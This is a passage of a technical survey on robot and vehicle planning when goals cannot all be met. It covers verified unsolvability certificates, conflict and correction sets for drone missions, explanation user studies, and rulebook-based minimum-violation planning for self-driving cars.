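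Wang and Abdulaziz first posted their method for such problems in October 2025. A translator turns the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. Each action becomes one machine, and another machine checks whether the goal has been reached. The existing program TChecker then searches the network and, if the goal is unreachable, produces a certificate of this, which a separate program checks.

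The main risk is that the translation loses a possible plan. The certificate could then correctly show that the network can't reach its goal, even though the mission has a valid plan. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that whenever the planning problem has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal. So if the network can't reach the goal, there is no plan. The network can sometimes reach the goal when no plan exists, because the translation checks numerical conditions only at the start and end of each action. In those cases, the system fails to detect that the problem is unsolvable.

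Nobody has to trust TChecker, because the checker would reject a bad certificate, and the checker itself has a correctness proof. Wang and Abdulaziz list what a user still has to trust:

- the parser that reads the problem file
- the grounder, which turns general action templates into actions on particular objects
- the kernel of Isabelle, the core program that checks its proofs
- Isabelle's code generator, which turns the proved algorithms into a program
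- the compiler, the runtime software and the hardware

The grounder is probably the weakest of these. If it omits an action, the certificate may correctly prove that the grounded problem is unsolvable even though the original problem has a solution. Wang and Abdulaziz plan to verify the grounder. Users also have to trust the model, since no proof can show that the match burns for 5 seconds.

A 2026 revision covers numerical quantities such as battery levels. AI wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines of code and proof for this extension. Isabelle's kernel checks every proof step, so AI authorship is little reason to doubt the proof, but a person still has to read the definitions to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

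In tests on 397 unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes for each, the system certified 75 as unsolvable. Four of the five unverified methods that Wang and Abdulaziz ran for comparison detected between 66 and 146, and the fifth detected two. Of the 75, 68 came from a group of 240 problems about robots that carry pallets on limited battery power. In a similar group of 128 problems, the robots had more battery relative to the energy needed to move, and the system certified none. The extra energy wasn't enough to complete the mission, but it let the robots do many more things before they failed, and the search had to cover them all. One of the unverified planners found 101 of the pallet problems unsolvable by checking whether any robot had enough charge to move. A builder should run quick checks like that before attempting a full proof.

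### When a grasp or a path fails

A robot arm needs a sequence of actions and the movements that carry them out. In task and motion planning, a task planner proposes the actions and a motion planner searches for a grasp and a collision-free path for each one. *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real* (2024) describes the usual loop. When the motion planner fails on an action, the program adds a restriction to the task planner, which then searches for a different plan.

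*COAST* (2024) gives the example of an arm that has to move an apple from a table to a rack. If the arm can't pick up the apple, the program records that fact in the start state, and the task planner stops proposing the action. If the arm can pick up the apple but can't place it on the rack, the program only forbids placing it there directly after the same earlier actions. The arm might still succeed after doing something else first, such as moving a bowl out of the way.

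A narrow restriction may rule out only one plan out of thousands, so the program can spend a long time rejecting plans that fail for the same reason. *LLM3* (2024) points out that a motion planner by default reports only whether it found a path. Its system also reports whether the failure was a collision or a position out of reach. The program in *A Conflict-driven Interface between Symbolic Planning and Nonlinear Constraint Solving* (Ortiz-Haro, Karpas and colleagues, 2022) looks for a minimal set of motion constraints that can't all hold together. It then writes this conflict into the task description, which rules out every plan that contains it.

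All of this assumes that when the motion planner fails to find a path, none exists. Suppose it gives up after searching ten seconds for a path to the rack. If the program makes the resulting restriction permanent, it may rule out the only plan that works and report a feasible task as infeasible. If it keeps the restriction only until it can try again with more time, it will search forever on an infeasible task. When the task planner in *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real* has no alternatives left, it reports that either the problem is infeasible or the program should clear the restrictions and start again with more time for motion planning. *Factored Task and Motion Planning with Combined Optimization, Sampling and Learning* (2024) proves that its planner finds a plan whenever one exists, but only if the motion-level solver always finds a solution when there is one. Solvers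 that can stop at a poor local solution or run out of time don't meet that condition.

A proof that no safe path exists would justify a permanent restriction. But each proof available for robot arms covers only one start and one goal configuration, and an arm can grasp an apple in infinitely many ways. A builder who needs a definite answer could limit the arm to a fixed list of grasps and positions and prove each combination infeasible. This would prove the task infeasible only for that list, and a grasp outside it might still work.

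For robots that act using learned skills instead of planned paths, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) estimates the probability that a sequence of skills will succeed and looks for the sequence with the highest estimate. If every estimate is low, the robot has good reason to ask for help, but it hasn't proved that the task is infeasible.

### When the environment moves too

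The right action for a robot that works among people and doors depends on what the people do and whether the doors are open, so a fixed sequence of actions is not enough. The robot's designer can instead write a specification that states what the robot must do and what they assume about its environment. A synthesis program then tries to build a controller that meets the requirements under any behavior of the environment that the assumptions allow.

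*Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) distinguishes two reasons why no such controller may exist. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot would fail in every environment, such as when it is ordered to patrol two unconnected rooms. A specification is unrealizable if at least one permitted environment can make the robot fail, for example by closing the only door between the rooms.

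One of their examples has a robot in a row of rooms, with four requirements:

1. The robot starts at the left end.
2. It must not be in room 5 while it senses a person.
3. Its camera must always be on.
4. It must reach the goal at the right end.

The robot has to pass through room 5 to reach the goal. The specification contains no assumptions about people, so the environment can stop the robot from reaching the goal by keeping the person sensor on forever. Such a strategy is called a counter-strategy, and a program can compute it and show it to the designer. The robot never breaks a safety constraint, but it can drive around the rooms on the left indefinitely without reaching the goal, which is called livelock. In a deadlock, it would have no permitted move.

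To leave out irrelevant requirements, such as the one about the camera, Raman and Kress-Gazit compute a minimal unsynthesizable core, a set of requirements that no controller can meet together, although a controller exists for any smaller part of the set. The robot still fails without the camera requirement, so that requirement is not in the core. Without the rule about people, the robot can drive straight through. Without the goal, it has nothing to reach, and without the fixed start, it could begin at the goal. The core therefore consists of requirements 1, 2 and 4. An earlier method would have returned all the safety requirements, including the one about the camera. A specification can have several minimal cores of different sizes, and Raman and Kress-Gazit knew of no practical way to find the smallest. Mission goals that conflict with one another form minimal sets in the same way.

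An unrealizable specification may still work on most days, because people rarely block a doorway indefinitely. The counter-strategy helps the designer see which assumption is missing. Here, the designer could assume that room 5 always clears eventually. The robot could then wait and go through, provided it can leave the room as soon as a person appears.

Real robots can't always react instantly. In *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give the example of a robot that has to visit two rooms and avoid the door between them when it is closed. A controller exists if the robot can stop instantly. A robot with inertia may be unable to stop when the door starts to close, so the same specification can be unrealizable for that robot. Their program looks for additions that would make it realizable, such as the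 assumption that the door never closes when the robot is within a metre of it. This is a good repair if the designer controls the door. If a stranger shuts it while the robot is that close, the guarantee no longer holds and the robot has to replan.

### Making an unwanted goal unreachable

A designer can also use proofs of unsolvability to check whether a system is safe. The designer writes an accident as a goal, such as "the drone is inside the closed zone", and runs a planner to look for a way to reach it. If the planner finds a plan, it shows how the accident could happen. If the planner proves the task unsolvable, no sequence of the modelled actions leads to the accident.

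*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, April 2026) describes programs that also automate the repair. They change the actions until the unwanted goal is unreachable, with as few changes as possible. In the running example, an office should never both approve an application and escalate it because of concerns about the client. A planner finds that staff can submit the application, escalate it and then approve it directly. One repair is to require a "safe client" before direct approval.

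The programs may add a precondition to an action, remove something the action makes true, or add something it makes false. Pozanco and colleagues prove that every plan for the changed task also works in the original, so these repairs can't open a new way to reach the unwanted goal, whereas engineers' manual patches can.

They tried three approaches:

- *Block every plan.* A planner lists all the plans that reach the unwanted goal without repeating a state, and an optimiser finds the fewest changes that block them all.
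- *Search through the changes.* A planner finds one plan, the program tries changes that break it, and the process repeats until no plan is left.
- *Remove one fact.* The program picks one fact that the unwanted goal requires and deletes it from the effects of every action that produces it.

Removing one fact worked on all 90 test problems and was the fastest approach, but it made about 48% more changes than necessary on the artificial problems that Pozanco and colleagues generated. Blocking every plan guarantees the fewest changes, but it ran out of memory on 43 problems. A version that listed at most 100 plans succeeded on 49. When the limit was 10 plans, the changes left the unwanted goal reachable by some other plan on 50 problems, so a designer who uses such a shortcut has to run the planner again afterwards. Searching through the changes solved 42 problems when the program tried all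 small sets of changes first, and 43 when it followed one sequence of up to 15 changes at a time. The deeper search took 36% less time on average but made 79% more changes.

Some repairs were formally correct but made no practical sense. In a problem about stacking blocks, one repair disabled an action by requiring a block to be on top of itself. In a satellite problem, another allowed an instrument to be calibrated only if it was already calibrated. Pozanco and colleagues suggest limiting the changes the program may make.

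Such limits are essential for physical systems. In an office, the designer decides what an action does and can remove an effect. The fastest method would protect the closed zone by deleting "the drone is inside the zone" from the effects of flying there. The task would then be unsolvable in the model, but the real drone could still fly in. For a drone, the program should be allowed to add only preconditions that the flight software can enforce.

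The designer should also check that the intended goals are still reachable, because the definition of shielding doesn't require them to be. In the office example, the fastest method would remove the conflict by preventing any application from ever being approved, or any from ever being marked as escalated.

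## Finding which goals conflict and choosing what to drop

A proof of infeasibility doesn't show an operator how to change the mission. The energy certificate for sites A, B and D has seven numbers, and an operator who checks them all still has to work out that dropping any one site would solve the problem. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) points out that certificates suit programs that verify them better than people who want to know what went wrong.

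When people are shown a plan, they mostly ask about alternatives. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which asked why the planner had done one thing rather than another. Those participants were looking at plans that worked, but an operator who sees only "no plan exists" has nothing to compare and needs to know which goals conflict and which smaller missions are feasible.

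### Unsolvable subsets and correction sets

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define two kinds of set for a list of mission goals:

- A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves the others if any one of them is removed.
- A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals whose removal from the full list makes the rest feasible, although removing only part of the set would not.

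The drone's goals are to photograph A, B, C and D. It must also stay out of the closed zone and land at base with 20 units of energy. These are constraints rather than goals because nobody may drop them. The four sites give 16 possible missions, including the empty one. Seven are feasible: photographing none, any one or any two of A, B and D.

The drone's minimal unsolvable subsets are {C}, because of the closed zone, and {A, B, D}, because of the energy limit. The set {A, C} is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal because C is unsolvable alone.

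The minimal correction sets are {C, A}, {C, B} and {C, D}. Removing only C leaves three sites that together need too much energy, and removing only A leaves C on the list.

A correction set must contain at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset, since otherwise one of the conflicts would remain. Mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set. Conversely, removing at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset makes the mission feasible, because every infeasible mission contains at least one such subset. The minimal correction sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets. For the drone, a correction set must contain C from the first subset and one of A, B and D from the second, which gives the three sets above.

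Minimal correction sets can differ in size. Suppose that on another mission A conflicts with both B and D, but B and D are compatible. The minimal correction sets are then {A} and {B, D}. Dropping A loses only one photograph, but dropping B and D is better if A is worth more than the two together.

The operator can see from the subset {C} that C is infeasible, but not why. A program can find the reason by adding the safety constraints to the list before it looks for conflicts, much as unsynthesizable cores include the rules a robot must follow. If the drone has enough energy to reach C, the first conflict becomes {photograph C, stay out of the zone}, and the second is still {A, B, D}. Neither conflict includes the energy reserve, so the operator can see that opening the zone might help but waiving the reserve would not.

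Safety constraints should appear only in the diagnosis. If the program also computes correction sets from a list that includes them, it will suggest dropping the rule about the zone. For example, the planning tool in Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, treats goals, constraints and preferences alike unless the user marks an item as mandatory. A builder who uses such a tool has to mark every safety constraint as mandatory before an operator sees the options. The next section describes a different method for rules that a vehicle may break when it has no alternative.

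### Choosing the most valuable feasible goals

Choosing among the correction sets requires a value for each goal. Suppose a photograph of A is worth 5, one of B is worth 3 and one of D is worth 4.

| Sites dropped | Sites photographed | Energy used | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | B and D | 75 | 7 |
| C and B | A and D | 75 | 9 |
| C and D | A and B | 75 | 8 |

The best choice is to drop C and B. The value of C makes no difference, because no feasible mission includes it. When every goal has a positive value, the best mission drops a minimal correction set, since dropping any more goals would lose value without being needed for feasibility.

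Planners can also find the best mission directly, without listing the conflicts. This is called oversubscription planning, and according to Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, researchers introduced it for NASA missions such as scheduling a Mars rover's experiments. The input has three parts in addition to the usual start state and actions:

- *hard goals*, which every plan must achieve
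- *soft goals*, each with a value, which a plan may leave out
- a *cost bound*, which the total cost of the plan must not exceed

The planner looks for the plan with the highest total value among those that achieve the hard goals within the bound. For the drone, the hard goal is to return to base, the soft goals are the four photographs, and the bound is 80 units of energy. The model contains no action that enters the closed zone. Both safety constraints therefore hold in every plan the planner can return, however much a photograph is worth.

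Speck contrasts this with net-benefit planning, which measures costs and values in the same unit so the planner can subtract costs from values. That works for fuel that costs money, but not for a reserve, which is a safety constraint rather than a preference.

Oversubscription planning has the same worst-case complexity class as ordinary planning. Its main practical limitation is that someone has to list the soft goals in advance. If the list contains only "photograph D", the planner can't substitute a picture of D from further away that would use less energy. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) describes an alternative in which the planner generates new goals during the mission. It weighs how close each candidate is to the original goal, how well it fits the actions already taken and how many resources it would take to reach. In the paper's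 example, a truck running low on fuel unloads both packages at a point between their destinations.

### Why the subsets are expensive to compute

The simplest way to find all the conflicts is to run a planner on every possible subset of the goals. Most of these runs are unnecessary. Adding a goal never makes an infeasible mission feasible, so every subset of a feasible mission is also feasible. Five results are enough to tell which of the drone's 16 missions are feasible: C is infeasible by itself, the combination of A, B and D is infeasible, and each pair of goals from that combination is feasible.

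Treating a timeout as proof of infeasibility would corrupt the list of conflicts. If the planner times out on goals A and B and the program records the pair as infeasible, the list will gain a false conflict, {A, B}, and lose {A, B, D}, which will no longer count as minimal.

In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (2020), Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues sped up the computation by using symbolic search and skipping cases that can't change the result. Symbolic search processes whole sets of states at once, storing them in compact forms such as the decision diagrams used for certificates. It can work out which combinations of goals are achievable without a new search for each one.

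Faster search doesn't help when the list of conflicts and fixes is long. Suppose a drone has 20 equally distant sites to visit and enough energy for any ten. Every group of 11 sites is then a minimal unsolvable subset, and there are 167,960 such groups. Every group of ten is a minimal correction set, which adds another 184,756. With ten sites and energy for five, there are only 210 minimal unsolvable subsets and 252 minimal correction sets.

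Real missions usually have more structure, so the numbers are smaller but hard to predict. In the planning tasks researchers have used to test these explanations, 15 goals produced 37 minimal unsolvable subsets, 14 goals produced 102, and 19 goals produced 224, along with 313 correction sets. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all the conflicts before their participants arrived, because doing so on demand would have taken too long. A drone operator could do the same before take-off, but would have to repeat the calculation whenever the battery level or the map changed.

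A program that needs only one conflict can find it much faster. It starts with an infeasible list and removes each goal in turn, putting the goal back only if the rest becomes feasible without it. This takes one planner run per goal. For the drone, trying the sites in alphabetical order yields {C}. This result omits the energy conflict, so an operator who drops C will have the mission refused again. To avoid this, the program can drop C automatically and repeat the search until the remaining mission is feasible, then report all the conflicts in one message.

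### When someone can change the conditions instead

A correction set changes only the goals, but sometimes it is easier to change the conditions, for example by getting permission to enter a zone. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that looks for "excuses", which are changes to the start state that would make an unsolvable task solvable. For the shed with its key locked inside, one excuse is that the door starts open. For the drone's conflict over A, B and D, one excuse is that the battery holds 130 units.

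Excuses are the most useful explanation for an operator who can grant a permission, open a door or swap a battery. But an unrestricted program may well suggest changes that nobody can make, which are useless. For example, the smallest change that would solve the problem of C is to suppose that the drone has already photographed C. The builder should therefore give the program a list of facts that someone can change, along with the person or authority who can change each one. Sreedharan and colleagues also object that an excuse gives a remedy but not an intuitive reason for the failure.

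A permission may also be worth less than it seems. Suppose C, like the other sites, is 20 units of energy from base and 35 from each other site. If the authorities open the zone, the drone can still visit only two sites. Each of the four groups of three sites is now a minimal unsolvable subset, and any two sites form a correction set. Without the permission, the best mission photographs A and D for a value of 9. With it, the drone can photograph C instead of D, which improves the mission only if C is worth more than 4. An operator should make this calculation before asking for the zone to be opened.

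Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso reviewed programs that change a task's actions, start state or goals, and found very few that can change more than one of these. Most could not compare one kind of change with another. For a small mission, a builder can work around this by running the oversubscription planner once for each permission on the list and comparing the values it returns.

### Finding where the mission fails

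To explain where a mission becomes impossible, Sreedharan and colleagues name the first necessary subgoal that the system can't reach. In their example, a passenger asks for one taxi for four people, and the service refuses because a new city rule allows only two passengers in a taxi. The first unreachable subgoal is having three passengers in the taxi, which every plan for the trip must include.

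An unsolvable task has no plans to extract such subgoals from, so their program first removes details until the task becomes solvable. It then works out what every plan for the simplified task must achieve, and in what order. Finally, it restores enough detail to make the task unsolvable again and tests the subgoals in order until one fails. On five standard planning problems, with no information about what the user already knew, average times ranged from 0.8 seconds to about six minutes.

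They also tested which explanations people preferred. Of 39 participants who passed a control question, 37 preferred an explanation based on the unreachable subgoal to a list of three failed plans. In a second group of about 60, three quarters chose an explanation that named the subgoal over one that only showed how a single plan failed. Participants chose between explanations in a written dialogue, so the results don't show whether the explanations would help anyone repair a mission.

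Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, developed a similar method for hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. Their example is a rover on a grid of 25 cells, some of them blocked. It starts with 10 units of charge and has to collect soil and rock samples and then reach a base station. The program works in three steps:

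1. It ignores the battery and lists every path, up to a chosen length, that completes the task.
2. It finds the longest sequence of cells that all these paths visit in the same order. These cells are the unavoidable waypoints.
3. It takes the battery into account again and checks the waypoints in order until it finds one that the rover can't reach.

The rover has seven waypoints before its last stretch to the base station, and the sixth is the first it can't reach. It uses 8 units of charge getting to the fifth and has 2 left, but the fifth is on a slope that takes 3 to cross. An engineer can conclude that the rover needs more charge or a gentler route.

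The method works best when the map has bottlenecks. In two of the test problems, no single location separated the start from the goal, so the program found only the start and the goal. The number of paths grows quickly with the limit on path length. For the rover, raising the limit from 12 steps to 20 increased the number of paths from 3 to 34,361 and the memory used from 7.5 to 472 megabytes. But a low limit can produce false waypoints, because a longer path might avoid them.

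Neither approach would help much with the drone's energy conflict. The drone can reach A, B and D separately and visit them in any order, so the first thing it can't do is land with all three photographs. That is the whole mission, so it doesn't tell the operator what to drop. Correction sets are more useful for conflicts over a shared resource.

In hybrid systems, the program may also be explaining why no plan exists when one does. Sarwar (2025) notes in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists for such a system. Sarwar and Ray chose test problems that they already knew to be unsolvable.

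### Do the explanations help people choose?

Eifler and Hoffmann ran the first user study of explanations based on minimal unsolvable subsets. Six planning researchers from their own group planned deliveries using two trucks with three units of fuel each. They could choose among 11 goals and preferences worth 1 to 3 points each, and the best possible plan was worth 14. In each of up to ten rounds, a participant selected which goals and preferences the plan had to satisfy, and a planning tool returned a plan or reported that none existed. Three of the six could also ask why a plan left out a goal or preference, and the tool listed what they would have to give up to include it.

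All three participants with explanations reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 rounds. Of the three without them, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. The study is too small to show that the explanations caused the difference, and half a point is little when everyone finished far below 14. Almost all the participants began with an impossible selection of goals, but the tool could only answer questions about plans that existed. Most of them said they missed being able to ask why their selection was unsolvable, and this complaint is more informative than the scores.

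In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 100 paid online participants for each of three tasks, and let them ask about impossible selections. People given explanations scored significantly higher throughout a family scheduling task and from about 15 minutes onwards in a delivery task. In a Mars rover task with 102 minimal unsolvable subsets, the groups' scores did not differ significantly after 30 minutes (p = 0.88 for the means).

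The advantage may be partly due to how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who had access to the explanations but never asked a question, and reported a 25% dropout rate among first-time users. They had no equivalent test of effort for the group without explanations.

In March 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues put language models between the user and the planner. One model suggests questions, another translates the user's question into a formal query, and a third puts the answer into ordinary language. A fourth can translate new goals, but the researchers switched it off for the study. Conventional algorithms still compute the plans and the conflicts, so the language models can misreport a conflict but can't change which goals are feasible.

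In an online study, 131 participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities, with a maximum score of 27. All of them had access to explanations, which 66 could get by chatting with language models and 65 by choosing from fixed questions. The chat group averaged 20.8 points and the fixed-question group 20.5. Ten people in the chat group and nine in the other reached the maximum. Neither difference is meaningful, although the chat group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. People in the chat group who asked more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but this may only mean that more motivated participants did both.

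The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system had translated 91 correctly. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now outdated model, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. They did not measure whether the final explanations were accurate. Errors in the explanations are the more serious risk for an operator, because if a fluent summary omits one of two conflicts, the operator will fix only the other and the mission will be refused again, just as if the program had found only one. The interface should show the computed conflicts next to the summary.

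### When nobody knows what the goals are worth

Operators often can't assign a numerical value to a goal such as taking a photograph. Eifler and Hoffmann describe a space mission where researchers from different fields share a control centre and each group wants different data. Choosing any set of values would settle their disagreement before planning began, and the planner would then return the "best" plan using numbers that nobody really believes.

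The system can present the options and let people choose. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles (2023)* recommends this when the planner doesn't know which soft goals the user prefers. The planner should return every plan that isn't dominated, meaning that no other plan achieves the same goals and more. For the drone, these are the plans that photograph A and B, A and D, or B and D. The operator can choose among them without giving each site an exact value, just by knowing which of the three matters least.

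Nobody will read through 313 correction sets, so the system can instead ask the operator which goals they refuse to give up, remove every set that contains one of those goals, and repeat until only a few sets remain. If the drone's operator insists on A, only two options are left. If they insist on A, B and D, no options are left, and the system can show the energy conflict as the reason.

The user studies provide little evidence on whether people make good choices this way. In all three, the researchers gave every goal a fixed value and told participants to maximise the total. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption that preferences are hard to express as numbers, but they needed a way to score the results. With known values, an oversubscription planner could have found the best plan without the participants. The studies therefore measured how well people solve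 an optimisation problem by hand, not whether explanations help them discover what they want.

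## Breaking lower-ranked rules when not all can be kept

A self-driving car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and must cross the lane line to pass it with enough clearance. Unlike the drone, which could drop a site and still do something useful, the car has only one goal, and dropping it would leave a passenger sitting in the road. Most human drivers would check that the way is clear and cross the line. Minimum-violation planning lets a program do the same by choosing the plan that breaks the ranked rules least when no plan keeps them all.

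Suppose the car has three options:

| Option | Clearance shortfall (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

Each column is a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.

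The choice of scoring function matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that must speed gets the same score however far it exceeds the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

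### Ranking and weighting

A strict ranking compares two plans on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way. If clearance ranks first, then staying within the line, then avoiding delay, the car rejects squeezing past because it leaves too little clearance. Crossing the line and waiting tie on clearance, so the car waits because that keeps it within the line. It would wait ten hours as well as ten minutes, because no delay can outweigh even a centimetre over the line. If avoiding delay ranks above staying within the line, the car crosses.

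A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1000 for clearance, 100 for the line and 1 for delay, the totals are 600 for waiting, 128 for crossing and 110 for squeezing past. The car chooses the lowest total and squeezes past, breaking the clearance rule even though it has the largest weight and the other two options would keep it. Raising the clearance weight to 10,000 increases the total for squeezing past to 1,010, so the car crosses the line instead. But if the gap were only 1 centimetre too narrow, that total would be 110 again and the car would squeeze past.

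Strict ranking can choose a plan for an extra centimetre of clearance, however badly that plan does on lower-ranked rules, which is an argument for using weights instead. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) accept that ranking is too sensitive to such small differences. In their example, two plans score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), and ranking selects the first because it is better by 0.001 on the top rule, despite being much worse on the other. They still prefer ranking because good weights are hard to tune and vary between scenarios, and they deal with the sensitivity by rounding the scores.

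### Leaving part of the order open

A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, though some pairs of rules may be left unranked. Censi and colleagues define plan x as at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y. When every rule has its own rank, this is lexicographic order.

Suppose the clearance rule ranks above both the line rule and the delay rule, which are not ranked against each other. Crossing the line and waiting are both better than squeezing past, because crossing is worse only on the line rule and waiting only on the delay rule, while both are better on clearance, which ranks higher. Crossing and waiting are incomparable, since each is worse than the other on one rule and no higher-ranked rule separates them. The rulebook rules out squeezing past but doesn't determine whether to cross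 or wait.

Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a shared rulebook can set the important priorities and leave the rest to each manufacturer. They prove that three changes never reverse an existing preference in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging equally ranked rules into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. A city could refine a national rulebook in these ways. Inserting a new rule higher up can reverse existing preferences.

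The car still has to act when the ranking of rules leaves a choice open. At nuTonomy, the self-driving company where Censi and colleagues worked, developers resolved the remaining ambiguities until the order was complete. If nobody does this, the choice depends on how the search breaks ties, and the car may wait one day and cross the next in the same situation.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, avoid the problem by requiring that any two rules have either different ranks or explicitly the same rank. When two plans' worst violations have the same rank, they choose the plan with the smaller maximum violation score at that rank. Because the scores can be in different units, such as metres and seconds, they convert each one to a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing those scales is much like choosing weights, but it only affects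 comparisons within a rank.

### From a golf cart to rulebooks

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) adapts RRT*, a variant of the tree-growing planner RRT, to roads where a car cannot reach its goal without breaking a rule. The planner considers only routes that reach the goal and avoid obstacles. It chooses the route that violates the rules least and, if several tie, the fastest of them.

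The method scores most rules by the shortest total time that would have to be cut from the trip for the rest of the trip to comply. The tests ranked rules in three levels. Staying off the sidewalk came first, and not crossing solid centre lines came second. The third level combined penalties for driving in the wrong direction (1 point per second) and crossing a dotted line (10 points per crossing).

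In one simulation, the car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. Without the penalty for crossing dotted lines, it returned to its lane between them. With the penalty, it stayed in the oncoming lane until it had passed both, because it chose the lower score and staying scored 84.1 points, compared with 87.4 for returning. A somewhat smaller penalty would have reversed the choice, so the weights can still determine how long a car spends in the oncoming lane.

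The planner's first answer may also break rules unnecessarily. In another simulation, the best plan after 60 seconds of computing had a violation score of 28.3 for the lowest-ranked rules. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route that scored 1.6. The planner converges to the least possible violation as the number of samples grows, but a car that acts early can only use the best plan found so far.

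Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore, at about 10 km/h. The cart passed a stalled car in the oncoming lane, then returned to its own lane even though cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter. They reported no success rate for this demonstration.

The 2019 rulebooks allowed any scoring function and did not require every rule to be ranked against every other. Censi and colleagues tested several orders on a Renault Zoe that had to pass a stationary vehicle. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and it crossed the lane line when clearance ranked higher.

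Another test made a collision unavoidable. Two virtual vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle harder but was not at fault.

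Xiao and colleagues added detailed vehicle dynamics. Their program first searches for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the rules in the lowest rank, then the next, and so on through the combinations until it finds a feasible trajectory. With N ranks there are 2^N combinations, which is 8 for three ranks but 4,096 for twelve. Censi and colleagues expected a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore to have about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups.

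The same program can be used to evaluate a drive afterwards. A recorded trajectory fails if the program finds another that the car could have driven while violating the rules less. A car that crossed a line to get past a broken-down vehicle therefore passes if every alternative was worse. Xiao and colleagues warn that this test would also fail a drive for a tiny avoidable violation, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

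### The lexicographic planner of April 2026

Halder and colleagues use a broken-down vehicle as their main example. Their planner runs only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs its plan, has failed to keep every rule. It works in four steps:

1. *Measure.* Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on quantities over time, such as "always stay between the lane boundaries". The program calculates the rule's robustness, a number that is negative when the plan breaks the rule and shows by how much.
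2. *Round.* It converts each violation to a whole-number level. Level 0 means no violation, and chosen thresholds separate the other levels.
3. *Pack.* It writes the levels in binary, one after another with the top rule first, and reads the result as a single number.
4. *Search.* It simulates random variations of a steering and acceleration plan, shifts the plan towards the variations with the lowest numbers, and repeats with smaller variations. After 20 rounds, it returns the best plan it has seen.

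For the three options, suppose clearance has levels 0 and 1. Delay has levels 0 to 3, with thresholds at 30 and 120 seconds, and the line has levels 0 to 3, with thresholds at 0.5 and 1 metre. With delay ranked above the line, the packed numbers are:

| Option | Clearance | Delay | Line | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 01 11 | 7 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 11 00 | 12 |
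| Squeeze past | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 01 00 | 20 |

The car crosses. With the line ranked above delay, waiting scores 3, crossing 13 and squeezing past 17, so the car waits.

The packed number is a weighted sum, with weights of 16, 4 and 1. It preserves the ranking because every level is a whole number with a maximum. The two lower rules can add at most 15, while the smallest violation of the clearance rule adds 16, so no improvement on the lower rules can justify breaking the clearance rule.

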